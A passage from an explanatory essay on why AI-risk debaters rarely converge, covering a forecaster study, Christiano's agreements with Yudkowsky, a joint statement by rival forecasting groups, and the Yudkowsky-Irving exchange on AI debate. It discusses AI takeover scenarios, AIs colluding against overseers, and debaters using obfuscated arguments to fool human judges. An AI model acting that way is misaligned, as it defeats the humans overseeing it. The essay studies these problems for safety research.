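For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's view would not change at all if Christiano, Ngo and the others became half as worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly assumed that if people they trust had changed their minds, there must be new evidence. Sceptics did not expect a change in the alignment researchers' opinions to reflect such evidence. One sceptic said that since the researchers think so differently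 and have not convinced him now, he was not sure he should follow when they change their minds.

Several common topics of public argument had no value to the median person on either side. They included whether the American economy would average 4 percent growth until 2030, whether AI would write journal articles and popular apps on its own, and whether the government would require tests before release.

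The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. The median probability was 43 percent among concerned participants and 2 percent among sceptics, and every concerned participant gave a higher probability than any sceptic. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. A bet on explosive growth, like the one between MacAskill's and Moll's sides, can therefore be resolved without bringing anyone closer to agreement about the danger.

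### Different dates and different burdens of proof

Karger said he was saddest that near-term expectations failed to explain the disagreement, because researchers could have tested those soon. The two groups disagreed much more clearly about the long run. Both thought "powerful AI", better than people at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work, was likely by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

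The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI causing extinction, halving the population or making average life miserable. The concerned group put the chance of at least one happening in the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group gave a 35 percent chance of such an outcome before 2100 and 3 percent in the century after, while the sceptics gave 7.6 percent and 12 percent for those periods, and 20 percent for the eight centuries after that.

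This agreement is real but smaller than it appears. A forecast for the year 3000 is close to a guess, and the wider set of outcomes mixes extinction with outcomes that people could recover from. The agreement does contradict the common view that the sceptics think AI is harmless, and some of them called their own figures worryingly high. The sceptics expected centuries between powerful AI and AI dominance because a long tail of important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and societies might choose not to deploy the AI they had built. They gave this last possibility a 20 percent chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

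The researchers thought the disagreement about dates reflected different views of where the burden of proof lay. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out this century. Concerned participants thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves, since the arrival of humans had been fatal to many large animals. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while the concerned multiply the chances of everything that must go right to prevent one, so both get a small number. Hanson reached his figure of under 1 percent by the sceptics' method.

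Readers of the institute's summary argued over what this implied. One suggested that the concerned group might have needed its long theoretical arguments, not just preferred them, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will differ, while an opponent can point to the record. Another agreed but thought this did not help the group's case, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. In this reader's view, an argument's failure to move clever people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. The reader would have judged the study differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates even to 1 or 2 percent.

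This is the best argument the study produced for the sceptics, but it depends on their forecasting record carrying over to long-term questions. Tetlock and his colleagues based their confidence in superforecasters on short-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

### How far to trust the study

The sample was small and came from the two ends of opinion. The researchers chose sceptics whose estimates were still below 1 percent in the tournament after they had heard some of the other side's arguments, which partly screened out people who were easy to persuade. The study's funders also recommended many of the concerned participants. The concerned participants put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics, so the study was a weaker test of whether long engagement would change their minds.

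The estimates were also unsteady. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that two incidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people by 2030 would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour's thought on the same question, the median answer was 17 percent, below where the group had started. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent. The researchers also discarded thirteen forecasts, about 2 percent, because they were logically inconsistent. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them had just lowered their estimates because of policy. If people are this bad at predicting what will change their minds, the value of a crux based on those predictions is uncertain.

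*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the work, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The subtitle changed from exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration in 2024 to exploring its "limits" in 2025, which shows how the researchers had come to see it. Scholars who have tried the method on other subjects report more movement. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that nobody's had and 41 percent that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run joint studies that showed when each side's theory held, whereas the participants in 2023 had only each other's arguments and the news.

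### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. But those questions also covered renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, so the overall score is weak evidence of which group understood AI better.

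The experts seem to have forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters, though not well. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the mathematics Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts. Its summary of the institute's results is machine-written, so these figures need some caution. Applied to a single event, that ratio would be about 1.3 bits in the experts' favour.

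Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold. On the AI questions alone, the more worried group was more accurate. But this is a single comparison of two groups, and the questions were about the speed of AI progress, so a group could do well on them and still be wrong about extinction.

The sceptics' error about speed still weakens their case, because their low estimates of catastrophe this century rested heavily on expecting slow change. They may disagree, since the median sceptic in the 2023 study said that AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030 would not change their estimate. Most of the study's questions will have answers in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

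## Opponents who wrote down what they agreed on

The two groups in the 2023 study ended nearly eight bits apart, although each could list most of the other's arguments. A few opponents have gone further and published lists of what they agree on. Christiano listed his agreements with Yudkowsky in 2022, and two groups with opposite forecasts of AI's future signed a joint list in 2025.

### Christiano's list

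In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave more than forty numbered reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Christiano answered the same month with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a list of about twenty agreements and 27 disagreements.

The agreements would alarm most people outside the field. Christiano thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expected no consensus about the danger until such systems existed, and thought governments might respond uselessly even then. He expected AI to make the world unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of first having a large effect on it. He also thought that many alignment projects avoided the hardest problems, and that no existing plan was likely to work without extensive revision.

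One of the agreements helps explain why the rest of the dispute lasted. Christiano wrote that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and that they tend to settle hard disputes over method slowly, by seeing what works. He feared that this would not work for AI, because companies can probably sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. People would then have to rely unusually heavily on careful argument to settle the largest questions, and such argument had not led him and Yudkowsky to agree in 2021.

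The disagreements that matter most for strategy are about what people can learn, and what help they can get, from AI that is not yet able to take over. Yudkowsky stressed that humanity must succeed on its first critical try. Christiano thought Yudkowsky kept shifting from this claim to the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. He argued that AIs might try to deceive people before they were good at it, and that researchers could then study the attempts. He also rejected the idea that some group must carry out a pivotal act, and expected aligned AIs to reduce the danger step by step, partly by doing alignment research.

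That hope depends on people being able to check the research. Yudkowsky thought they could not, while Christiano answered that in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a look back at Yudkowsky's list, defended Yudkowsky with the example of an AI designing tiny machines that destroy GPUs. People might eventually understand the design, but could need months or years to be sure that the machines would leave humans and the AI's off switch alone. Christiano's evidence comes from fields where inventors rarely try to fool the people checking their work, so it is strong evidence about honest AI systems but weaker evidence about the ones Yudkowsky fears.

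Christiano proposed that developers deal with dishonest AI by training one AI to find convincing flaws in another's proposals. He thought this would work whatever either AI wanted. Yudkowsky expected strong AIs to cooperate against their overseers, and to be so good at manipulating people that debates between them would be pointless. Christiano saw no reason why AIs should become good at manipulation before research, since companies would mainly be training them to do research.

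He also disputed Yudkowsky's analogy with human evolution. He found animal breeding a closer comparison, because developers can choose which behaviour to reward. He thought that people bred for many generations to be friendly and cooperative would probably be friendly, at least until they were far cleverer than anyone now alive.

### How others read the list

Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered Christiano point by point, so we have only Christiano's account of what they agreed on. Ngo strongly endorsed many of Christiano's points, and Shah agreed with almost all of them. Another researcher had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky before seeing Christiano's, and found that the two lists overlapped a good deal. All three were informed readers, but Ngo and Shah had argued against Yudkowsky the year before and were hardly neutral.

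Shah changed Christiano's mind about one claim on Christiano's list, that AI would make human alignment research obsolete well before it understood most of the world better than people do. Shah doubted this, and Christiano agreed that he had been wrong and crossed it out. The exchange took only a few comments, perhaps because Shah accepted nearly everything else on the list and could focus on this claim.

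The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the list in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. She put Yudkowsky in a camp she called the Poets, and he objected to both the name and the description. He wrote that he did not believe anyone could solve alignment on paper or through experiments on systems weak enough to be safe. His message to humanity was to "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop and find ways to make themselves more intelligent before continuing.

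A commenter on Kosoy's review suggested a narrower version of the dispute. AI might improve gradually until it can do research by itself and then jump to superintelligence. The question would then be how hard it is to stop at a system that can do research but is not yet much more capable than people. Any plan to use AI for alignment research depends on the answer. Soares had proposed much the same question to Ngo in 2021.

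By 2026, opponents disagreed more about strategy than about how dangerous AI was. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* pointed out that MIRI, which now campaigns for an international halt, had nearly finished persuading leading experts that the risk was real, but had not persuaded them that an indefinite halt was better than trying as hard as possible to align AI.

Christiano may also have moved on takeoff. In the same discussion, somebody who had spoken to him a few days earlier reported that he now gave a slow takeoff, by his own four-year test, a 40 percent chance, down from about two thirds at the time of the 2021 debate. If this second-hand report is accurate, it is the largest shift on takeoff by any of the main debaters. It would not mean he had adopted the opposing view, since a steep but smooth takeoff can also fail his test. Another commenter made a similar point, saying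 that the scenario they had always found implausible was an AI improving itself within days or months before anything comparable exists.

### A joint statement

The second pair of opponents were further apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reworked Cotra's timelines, later worked at OpenAI, then left to run the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published the scenario *AI 2027*. They expect AI to improve continuously, but much faster once it automates AI research. They think this will more likely than not lead, within ten years, to AI that can do virtually everything people can do.

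Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions adopt any technology slowly. They think that for at least the next 50 years, humans will do many jobs better than the best AI.

Members of the two groups first debated in pairs. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side called the main disagreement "paradigmatic" because they expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to remove the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on. They wrote that their strongest reply was their entire published work. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly thought that a middle position was hard to find because the two sides had different ideas of what causes what.

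In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted what the two sides had in common, based on his conversations with all of them, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. The resulting list of eleven points appeared that November in the online edition of the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

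Both sides approved this list, unlike Christiano's. Its purpose was to record agreement, though, so readers can't infer much from its length about how much the two sides disagree on. On several points, they accepted the same sentence for different reasons, as the table shows.

| Both sides agree | Kokotajlo's side | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research | The benchmarks are poor measures of real jobs |
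| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will take much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will soon follow | It will spread like earlier technologies, held back by slow adoption |
| Alignment is unsolved and should not be the only defence | It is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Other controls can do much of the work |

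They also agreed that leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test their systems during and after training. They wanted governments to hire people who understand AI, protect whistleblowers and keep current AIs from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or official decisions. Both sides thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy. They also thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, so governments should watch for one. Yudkowsky had advised secrecy in 2021, but here people who expect an intelligence explosion asked for the information to be shared.

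### What they could sign without agreeing

The first two points on the list are conditional. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Suppose both sides put the chance of radical upheaval at 95 percent if strong AGI arrives within ten years and at 2 percent if it does not. Someone who thinks its arrival is 65 percent likely should expect about a 62 percent chance of upheaval, and someone who thinks it is 3 percent likely should expect about a 5 percent chance. Their estimates differ by almost 60 percentage points even though they agree about what strong AGI would do. The agreement is also partly a matter of definition, since both sides defined strong AGI as AI at least as good as top humans at learning, adapting and working alone.

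They disagree about whether anyone can build such a system in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which would limit the pace. They had written elsewhere that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better designs cannot remove these outside limits. But they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and would be more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement.

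That comes close to a crux, but neither side said how much self-improvement would count. A reader in the comments described a case in which AI handles 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research by 2027 while people still supply the new ideas, and asked whether Kokotajlo's side needed more than this for their forecast. Even if the automated 70 percent took no time at all, research would go at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor were also asked whether they were assuming that nobody would find a way for AI to learn complicated travel booking from ten examples instead of ten thousand. The two groups had promised to develop measures that would help tell their predicted futures apart, and these questions are a fair guide to what those measures should cover.

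Waiting will not quickly show which view is right. Both sides expected that the world in early 2029 would probably still look much as it did in 2025, though Kokotajlo's side said it only barely agreed. Suppose Kokotajlo's side gave this a 60 percent chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 99 percent. An ordinary 2029 would then be about 0.7 bits of evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, while strong AGI before that date would be more than five bits for Kokotajlo. As with the Olympiad bet, the most likely outcome would provide little evidence because both sides expect it.

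### What they have said since

When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *AI 2027*, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November 2025 their dates had moved two to four years toward their opponents' views, to 2030, 2035 and 2033, but they attributed the changes to events and a better forecasting model, not to the discussions.

They later reported that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, something forecast to take three years would take about 4.6. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the more important figure was how much AI was speeding up its own development, an effect the forecasters themselves estimated at only 17 percent of what they had predicted. Their whole forecast depends on that effect, so this is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor than the 65 percent figure. A commenter there pointed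 to the extraordinary growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign that businesses were adopting AI quickly, which is evidence in the other direction. The joint statement's forecast that AI might saturate even ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028 looks on course, since the best like-for-like score had passed 60 percent by September 2026.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan includes a slower research timetable, more transparency from laboratories and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Kapoor and Narayanan had already signed a call for more transparency. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a video on the plan, say it centres on a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. That goes well beyond the joint statement,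 and there seems little reason to negotiate such a ban if outside limits will prevent the explosions anyway.

Outsiders have also looked for common ground. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (RAND, 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues tried to turn polarised arguments into work on two goals they consider necessary in any case. The first is a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control of their lives, and the second is enough stability between rival powers to achieve it.

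Writing down the agreements did not visibly bring the long-run probabilities closer in either case. Christiano's reported odds and the dates from Kokotajlo's group did shift, but the shifts came later or had other causes. The lists were more useful for locating the disagreements. Christiano traced much of the strategic dispute to whether people can learn from weaker AIs and check their work, and the joint statement traced the other dispute to whether anything outside the laboratory limits self-improvement. Neither pair agreed on a result that would settle the matter.

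A regulator still could not tell from either list who was right about the 2030s. But a regulator does not need to know that to require audits or protect whistleblowers, because people who expect opposite futures recommend both. The regulator would have to judge the arguments, however, to decide whether to seek a treaty that delays superintelligence until 2040.

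## Yudkowsky and Irving on whether AI debate can work, 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2022 about whether developers could train one AI to expose the flaws in another's proposals. Four years later, Yudkowsky argued about the same idea with Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper on AI debate. They met in public at ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment held in Berkeley from 3 to 7 August 2026. According to *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*, the organisers expected 150 to 200 attendees, who could propose and lead their own sessions. According to the session's billing, the two men would "try and fail to settle all of their disagreements in one hour".

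Yudkowsky seems to have written the only detailed account of the hour-long discussion. He published it that September in *Cat-Belling Problems*, an essay he had mostly written in 2021. The video was not yet online, and Irving does not appear to have published an account, so readers know Irving's answers only from Yudkowsky's memory of them.

Irving had described his views at length five weeks earlier, in an interview that Tom Reed recorded for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He expected superintelligence most likely within two or three years. He knew of no strong argument that the leading laboratories' plans for controlling it would work, and he thought the right time to slow down was now, or some time ago. His view of the danger was therefore fairly close to that of Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop. But Irving still thought debate deserved research. Resolution,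 which he had just co-founded, divides its effort among several areas because nobody knows which will succeed. One is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, which includes AI debate.

### What judges need that coin flips lack

Yudkowsky argued that people who simply read an AI's plan for aligning a superintelligence would misjudge whether it would work. Having AIs debate the plan might not help, because people misjudge arguments as well as plans. In 2022 he had expected the AIs to cooperate, but even if they competed, people could still choose the wrong winner. He kept pressing Irving on this problem, asking how the system as a whole could produce reliable answers if most judges accept the same bad step in an argument.

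Yudkowsky then asked Irving to imagine that every judge flips a coin, in which case debate would fail. He asked what property judges need, beyond being statistically unbiased, that coin flips lack. According to Yudkowsky, Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him.

The question is hard because adding judges strengthens whatever tendency they already have. If 101 judges vote on which of two debaters is right, their mistakes are independent, and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each judge is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and with 1,001 such judges it is right less than once in a thousand votes. If each judge is right exactly 50 percent of the time, any number of them does no better than one.

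Judges also share many of their mistakes, a problem called correlated judge error. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20 percent of the time on the fifth, which involves a common prejudice. On average each judge is still right 60 percent of the time (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20). But a panel of 101 gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every question involving the prejudice wrong, so it is right about 80 percent of the time, instead of the 98 percent it would reach if the judges' mistakes were independent. Adding more judges would not help, because most of them are wrong on the same questions and their mistakes do not cancel.

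A debate can do worse than 80 percent, because a dishonest debater has some control over where the argument goes. In the earlier example of counting primes, there are 168 primes up to 1,000. After about ten halvings of the range, a debater who claims there are 169 has to defend the claim that one particular number is prime. The debater can choose that number at the start, and wins if the judges are wrong about it, even if they would be right about every other number up to 1,000. A good choice would be 91, which looks prime to many people but is 7 times 13.

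In this case, the honest debater can reply that 91 is 7 × 13, and any judge who can multiply will accept the reply. A shared mistake does no harm if there is a further step that the judges get right. Yudkowsky was asking what guarantees such a step when the subject is the alignment of a superintelligence. Researchers on scalable oversight assume that one exists. The British government's AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist until 2026, describes the aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones for which people can rely on human judgment. Yudkowsky doubted that people judge even the easier ones without a shared bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

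He compared the scheme to finding the length of the Emperor of China's nose by asking people who have never seen him. If their guesses typically differ by about a centimetre, the average of 10,000 guesses will be precise to about a tenth of a millimetre, but it will measure only what people imagine.

Several people at the conference told Yudkowsky that this exchange had surprised them and changed their views. They were judging a human debate about whether human judges can be trusted, so by his own argument their verdict is weak evidence. He does not report that either debater changed his mind. The question is close to a crux, because anyone who believes in AI debate needs an answer to it, but he does not report that either man agreed an answer would settle the matter.

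### The comparison with perpetual motion

Yudkowsky thought his question was the kind people should ask the inventor of an impossible machine. In the 1990s, a man on a mailing list claimed to have designed a spaceship drive that produced thrust without pushing anything backwards. Balls ran around the inside of a ring, moving faster on one side than the other. When readers pointed out that the forces needed to speed the balls up and slow them down would cancel the thrust, the inventor said he had added secret "compensators" and checked the total on a spreadsheet. Yudkowsky did not need to see the spreadsheet to know the design was wrong, because if every part conserves momentum, so does the whole, and adding parts only makes the mistake harder to find.

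He therefore thinks that someone with a solution to correlated error should be able to say briefly what overcomes it before describing the rest of the system. He named the essay after the Aesop fable in which mice admire a plan to bell the cat until an old mouse asks who will do it. He admitted that people can demand too much simplicity. For example, a critic of evolution might demand to see the one monkey that gave birth to a non-monkey, when the change actually happened through many small steps.

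One reader replied that anyone who asks which step breaks the rule must be able to name the rule. The rule for coin flips is that no way of combining them can reveal the truth, because a flip has no connection with the truth of the question. But real judges are right about many things, and no known rule prevents a debate from relying only on those. Yudkowsky's comparison gives Irving a good reason to look for a short answer, but it does not show that none exists.

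### Whether scholars can pick the right argument

In a footnote, Yudkowsky supported his doubts about judges with an argument from history. He thinks exceptional individuals often work out the right answer early from the available evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity, but the scholars around them cannot tell whose argument is right until an experiment makes it overwhelmingly obvious. In his view, science works better than medieval scholarship because scientists defer to experiments, and nobody has ever found a way to make a community judge arguments reliably. He gave Open Philanthropy's essay contest as a recent example of the problem.

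Continental drift is a good example for him. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once been joined, citing their matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, more than thirty years after Wegener's death. They accepted it after surveys found magnetic stripes in the sea floor arranged symmetrically on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as if new floor had been spreading outwards.

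But the geologists were right about one of their main objections, that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move a continent. They erred in giving this point more weight than the fossils and coastlines. If a debate had divided the dispute into small questions, they might have answered many correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem is evidence against his view. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a referee checking it found a step that Wiles could not justify. Wiles repaired the proof the following year with Richard Taylor's help. Computers had already confirmed the theorem for exponents up to about four million, but that could not prove it for the rest. Mathematicians found a real flaw in an outstanding colleague's argument and recognised when he had fixed it, without any experiment.

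Mathematicians do make shared mistakes. They accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong. Still, one commenter under *Cat-Belling Problems* was right that mathematics mostly works by what Yudkowsky calls the scholastic method, and mostly works well. A trained reader can check each step of a proof separately, and if every step is valid, so is the conclusion. An argument about whether a superintelligence will be safe is more like the geologists' problem, because people have to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other.

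### Every plan needs a judge

Another commenter was very sceptical of AI debate but did not think correlated error counted against it in particular. If people did all the alignment research themselves, they would still disagree, and someone would have to decide who was right. If that person had only average judgment, the project would fail with or without AI debate. The commenter suggested separating the hope that some technical plan would work in the hands of exceptionally careful and discerning people from the hope that such people will end up in charge. The commenter argued that evaluations of debate as a technique should assume a good judge, since the chance of getting a bad one already counts against every plan.

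The commenter also argued that debate might help a good judge, because someone who could produce a sound alignment plan alone, given enough time, could probably also recognise one by listening to a debate, and would do so faster than by working alone. Yudkowsky has presumably learned things from reading other people's debates that he would otherwise have worked out more slowly.

Yudkowsky did not accept this, even with himself as the judge. He expected to do much better than anyone the AI companies would choose, but said that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be clever enough to fool him about whether it had. This is a different objection from correlated error. Training an AI to win debates could teach it to get bad arguments past a particular judge, which human researchers are not usually trained to do. Suppose one bad argument in a thousand would fool most judges. A person who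 writes ten arguments in good faith has about a 1 percent chance of producing one. An AI that tries a million arguments during training will find about a thousand, and the training will reward it for using them again.

Irving accepts that training can have this effect. He told Reed that a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. He had noticed the same tendency in himself after playing too many weak opponents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the problem for AI systems that do alignment research. Optimisation concentrates these systems' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and the systems' arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate.

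AI systems that share training data and parameters may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten AI-written studies each provide evidence that doubles the odds that a system is safe. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if they all share one hidden assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one study. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may not work because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

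Human research and AI debate both need a judge, but judging is harder in AI debate. Yudkowsky can accept the commenter's point without defending human research, because he wants people to make themselves more intelligent before anyone chooses an alignment plan.

### Better judges and better arguments

Other replies suggested that judges might become reliable once they are capable enough. Trained mathematicians can judge proofs that most people cannot. Majority voting could make such a threshold sharp. If 10,001 independent judges are each right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. If each is right 51 percent of the time, that rises to about 98 percent. A small improvement in the judges could turn a harmful system into a very good one, provided that the improvement applied to every kind of question the debate might reach.

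The commenter who raised this possibility pointed out that Kokotajlo had read Cotra's forecast, praised it and moved the date much earlier. So at least one reader judged the forecast, Yudkowsky's favourite example, roughly as Yudkowsky did. But in 2021 an outsider would have struggled to tell Kokotajlo from all the others who also thought they knew which way Cotra was wrong.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's historical examples were unfair to debate, because scientists get credit for being right whether or not their explanations persuade anyone. A skilled debater, the commenter argued, would find out what was stopping the judges from believing the truth and deal with that first. The commenter still did not expect debate to work. The argument's weakness is that a dishonest debater can also study the judges, so debate needs the truth to be easier to defend than a falsehood.

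Irving doubts that it always is. In the interview he described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated and false argument in which neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar would demand to know where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Irving said nobody has a good solution to it. It can mislead even an unbiased judge, because the judge never hears the evidence that would decide the question. He thought it would probably hinder other forms of scalable oversight too. He also did not think current AI debaters could show how superintelligent ones would behave, because the current ones stop arguing coherently after a few exchanges.

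### Allowing for judges who are wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Irving's former team at UK AISI published in May 2025, had already proposed a partial remedy for shared mistakes. Yudkowsky does not mention the paper. The team assumed that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, written ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which questions those are. The mistakes may all be in the same direction. This is one possible answer to Yudkowsky's question, since coin flips are wrong on about half of all questions, while these judges are wrong on only a few, however biased they are on those.

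The protocol has two AI debaters. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Whenever the argument reaches a question for the human judges, Bob may replace their answer with his own, but only on a share ε of all questions. If Alice's statement is false, she can win only through the judges' mistakes, and she loses because those mistakes all fall within Bob's limit and he can overrule them. When her statement is true, she still has to make an argument that survives whichever answers Bob overrules. The protocol therefore rejects some true statements in order to keep out false ones, which is a sensible trade when the statement is that a powerful AI is safe.

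Much depends on which questions ε is a share of. If it is 1 percent of a million questions that people ordinarily answer, Bob may overrule the judges on 10,000 of them. If a debate about alignment depends on 500 unusual questions, he can overrule the judges on all 500, and Alice can hardly prove anything. A commenter reached the same pessimistic conclusion with an example from the theory of computation. If ε is instead 1 percent of the questions that trained debaters bring to the judges, Bob may overrule the judges on only about five of the 500, so Alice has a chance of proving true statements. But the team then has to assume that people are right about the other 495, even though a dishonest debater will steer towards questions that people get wrong. The team stressed how different these two sets of questions are and did not claim to have solved the problem.

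In practice, nobody could write out a complete list of the answers Bob would overrule, so the team proposed freezing a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it came up. Resetting Cliff every time would keep his answers consistent, and random sampling would show whether he was rejecting too many. But Cliff would need to think through a great deal beforehand, and the team was not sure how to avoid this.

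A reader asked how anyone would choose ε, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers to check the judges against. One reply was that on some questions, large teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it a little. The person who suggested this admitted that it was not a great option. It finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, which may be smaller than the judges' error rate. If the system works only when ε is below 1 percent, and people are wrong about 5 percent of the questions it asks them, a false claim that an AI is safe could still win.

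## Why the debaters rarely agreed

The table shows how ten debates, bets and studies came out on the three senses of convergence.

| Case | Did probabilities move closer? | Did the sides agree on what divides them and what would settle it? | Could an informed outsider tell who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, from 2008 | No | Partly on what divides them, not on a test | Only on side questions, years later |
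| Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff, 2021 | Not at the time | Largely on what divides them, not on a test | Partly on investment, not on takeoff |
| Their Olympiad bet, 2021 to 2025 | A little, before the terms were final | On a test, but of a side question | Yes, about the medal |
| Ngo, Shah and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Barely | Partly on what divides them, not on a test | No |
| Christiano's list, 2022 | No | Only Christiano's account exists | No |
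| Essay contest, 2023 | Judges hardly moved | No crux reported | No |
| Munk Debate, 2023 | Audience moved about three points | No | No |
| Experts and forecasters, 2023 | Slightly, perhaps because of the news | Partly, and the best test would close about 5% of the gap | Not yet |
| Joint statement, 2025 | Not because of the talks | Partly on what divides them, not on a test | No |
| Yudkowsky and Irving, 2026 | No change reported | Close on what divides them, not on a test | No |

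Most of the debaters identified at least part of the source of their disagreement. Only Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on an observation that would settle any point in dispute, and it concerned school mathematics. Outsiders could tell who was right only after the outcome was known. Yudkowsky took part in six of the ten cases, so his way of arguing could explain much of the pattern in the table, but the four cases without him did not produce agreement either.

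### What Aumann's theorem requires

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved the theorem that Yudkowsky cited in 2008. It rules out lasting disagreement between ideal Bayesians who know each other's opinions (common knowledge) and would believe the same things if they had the same information (common priors).

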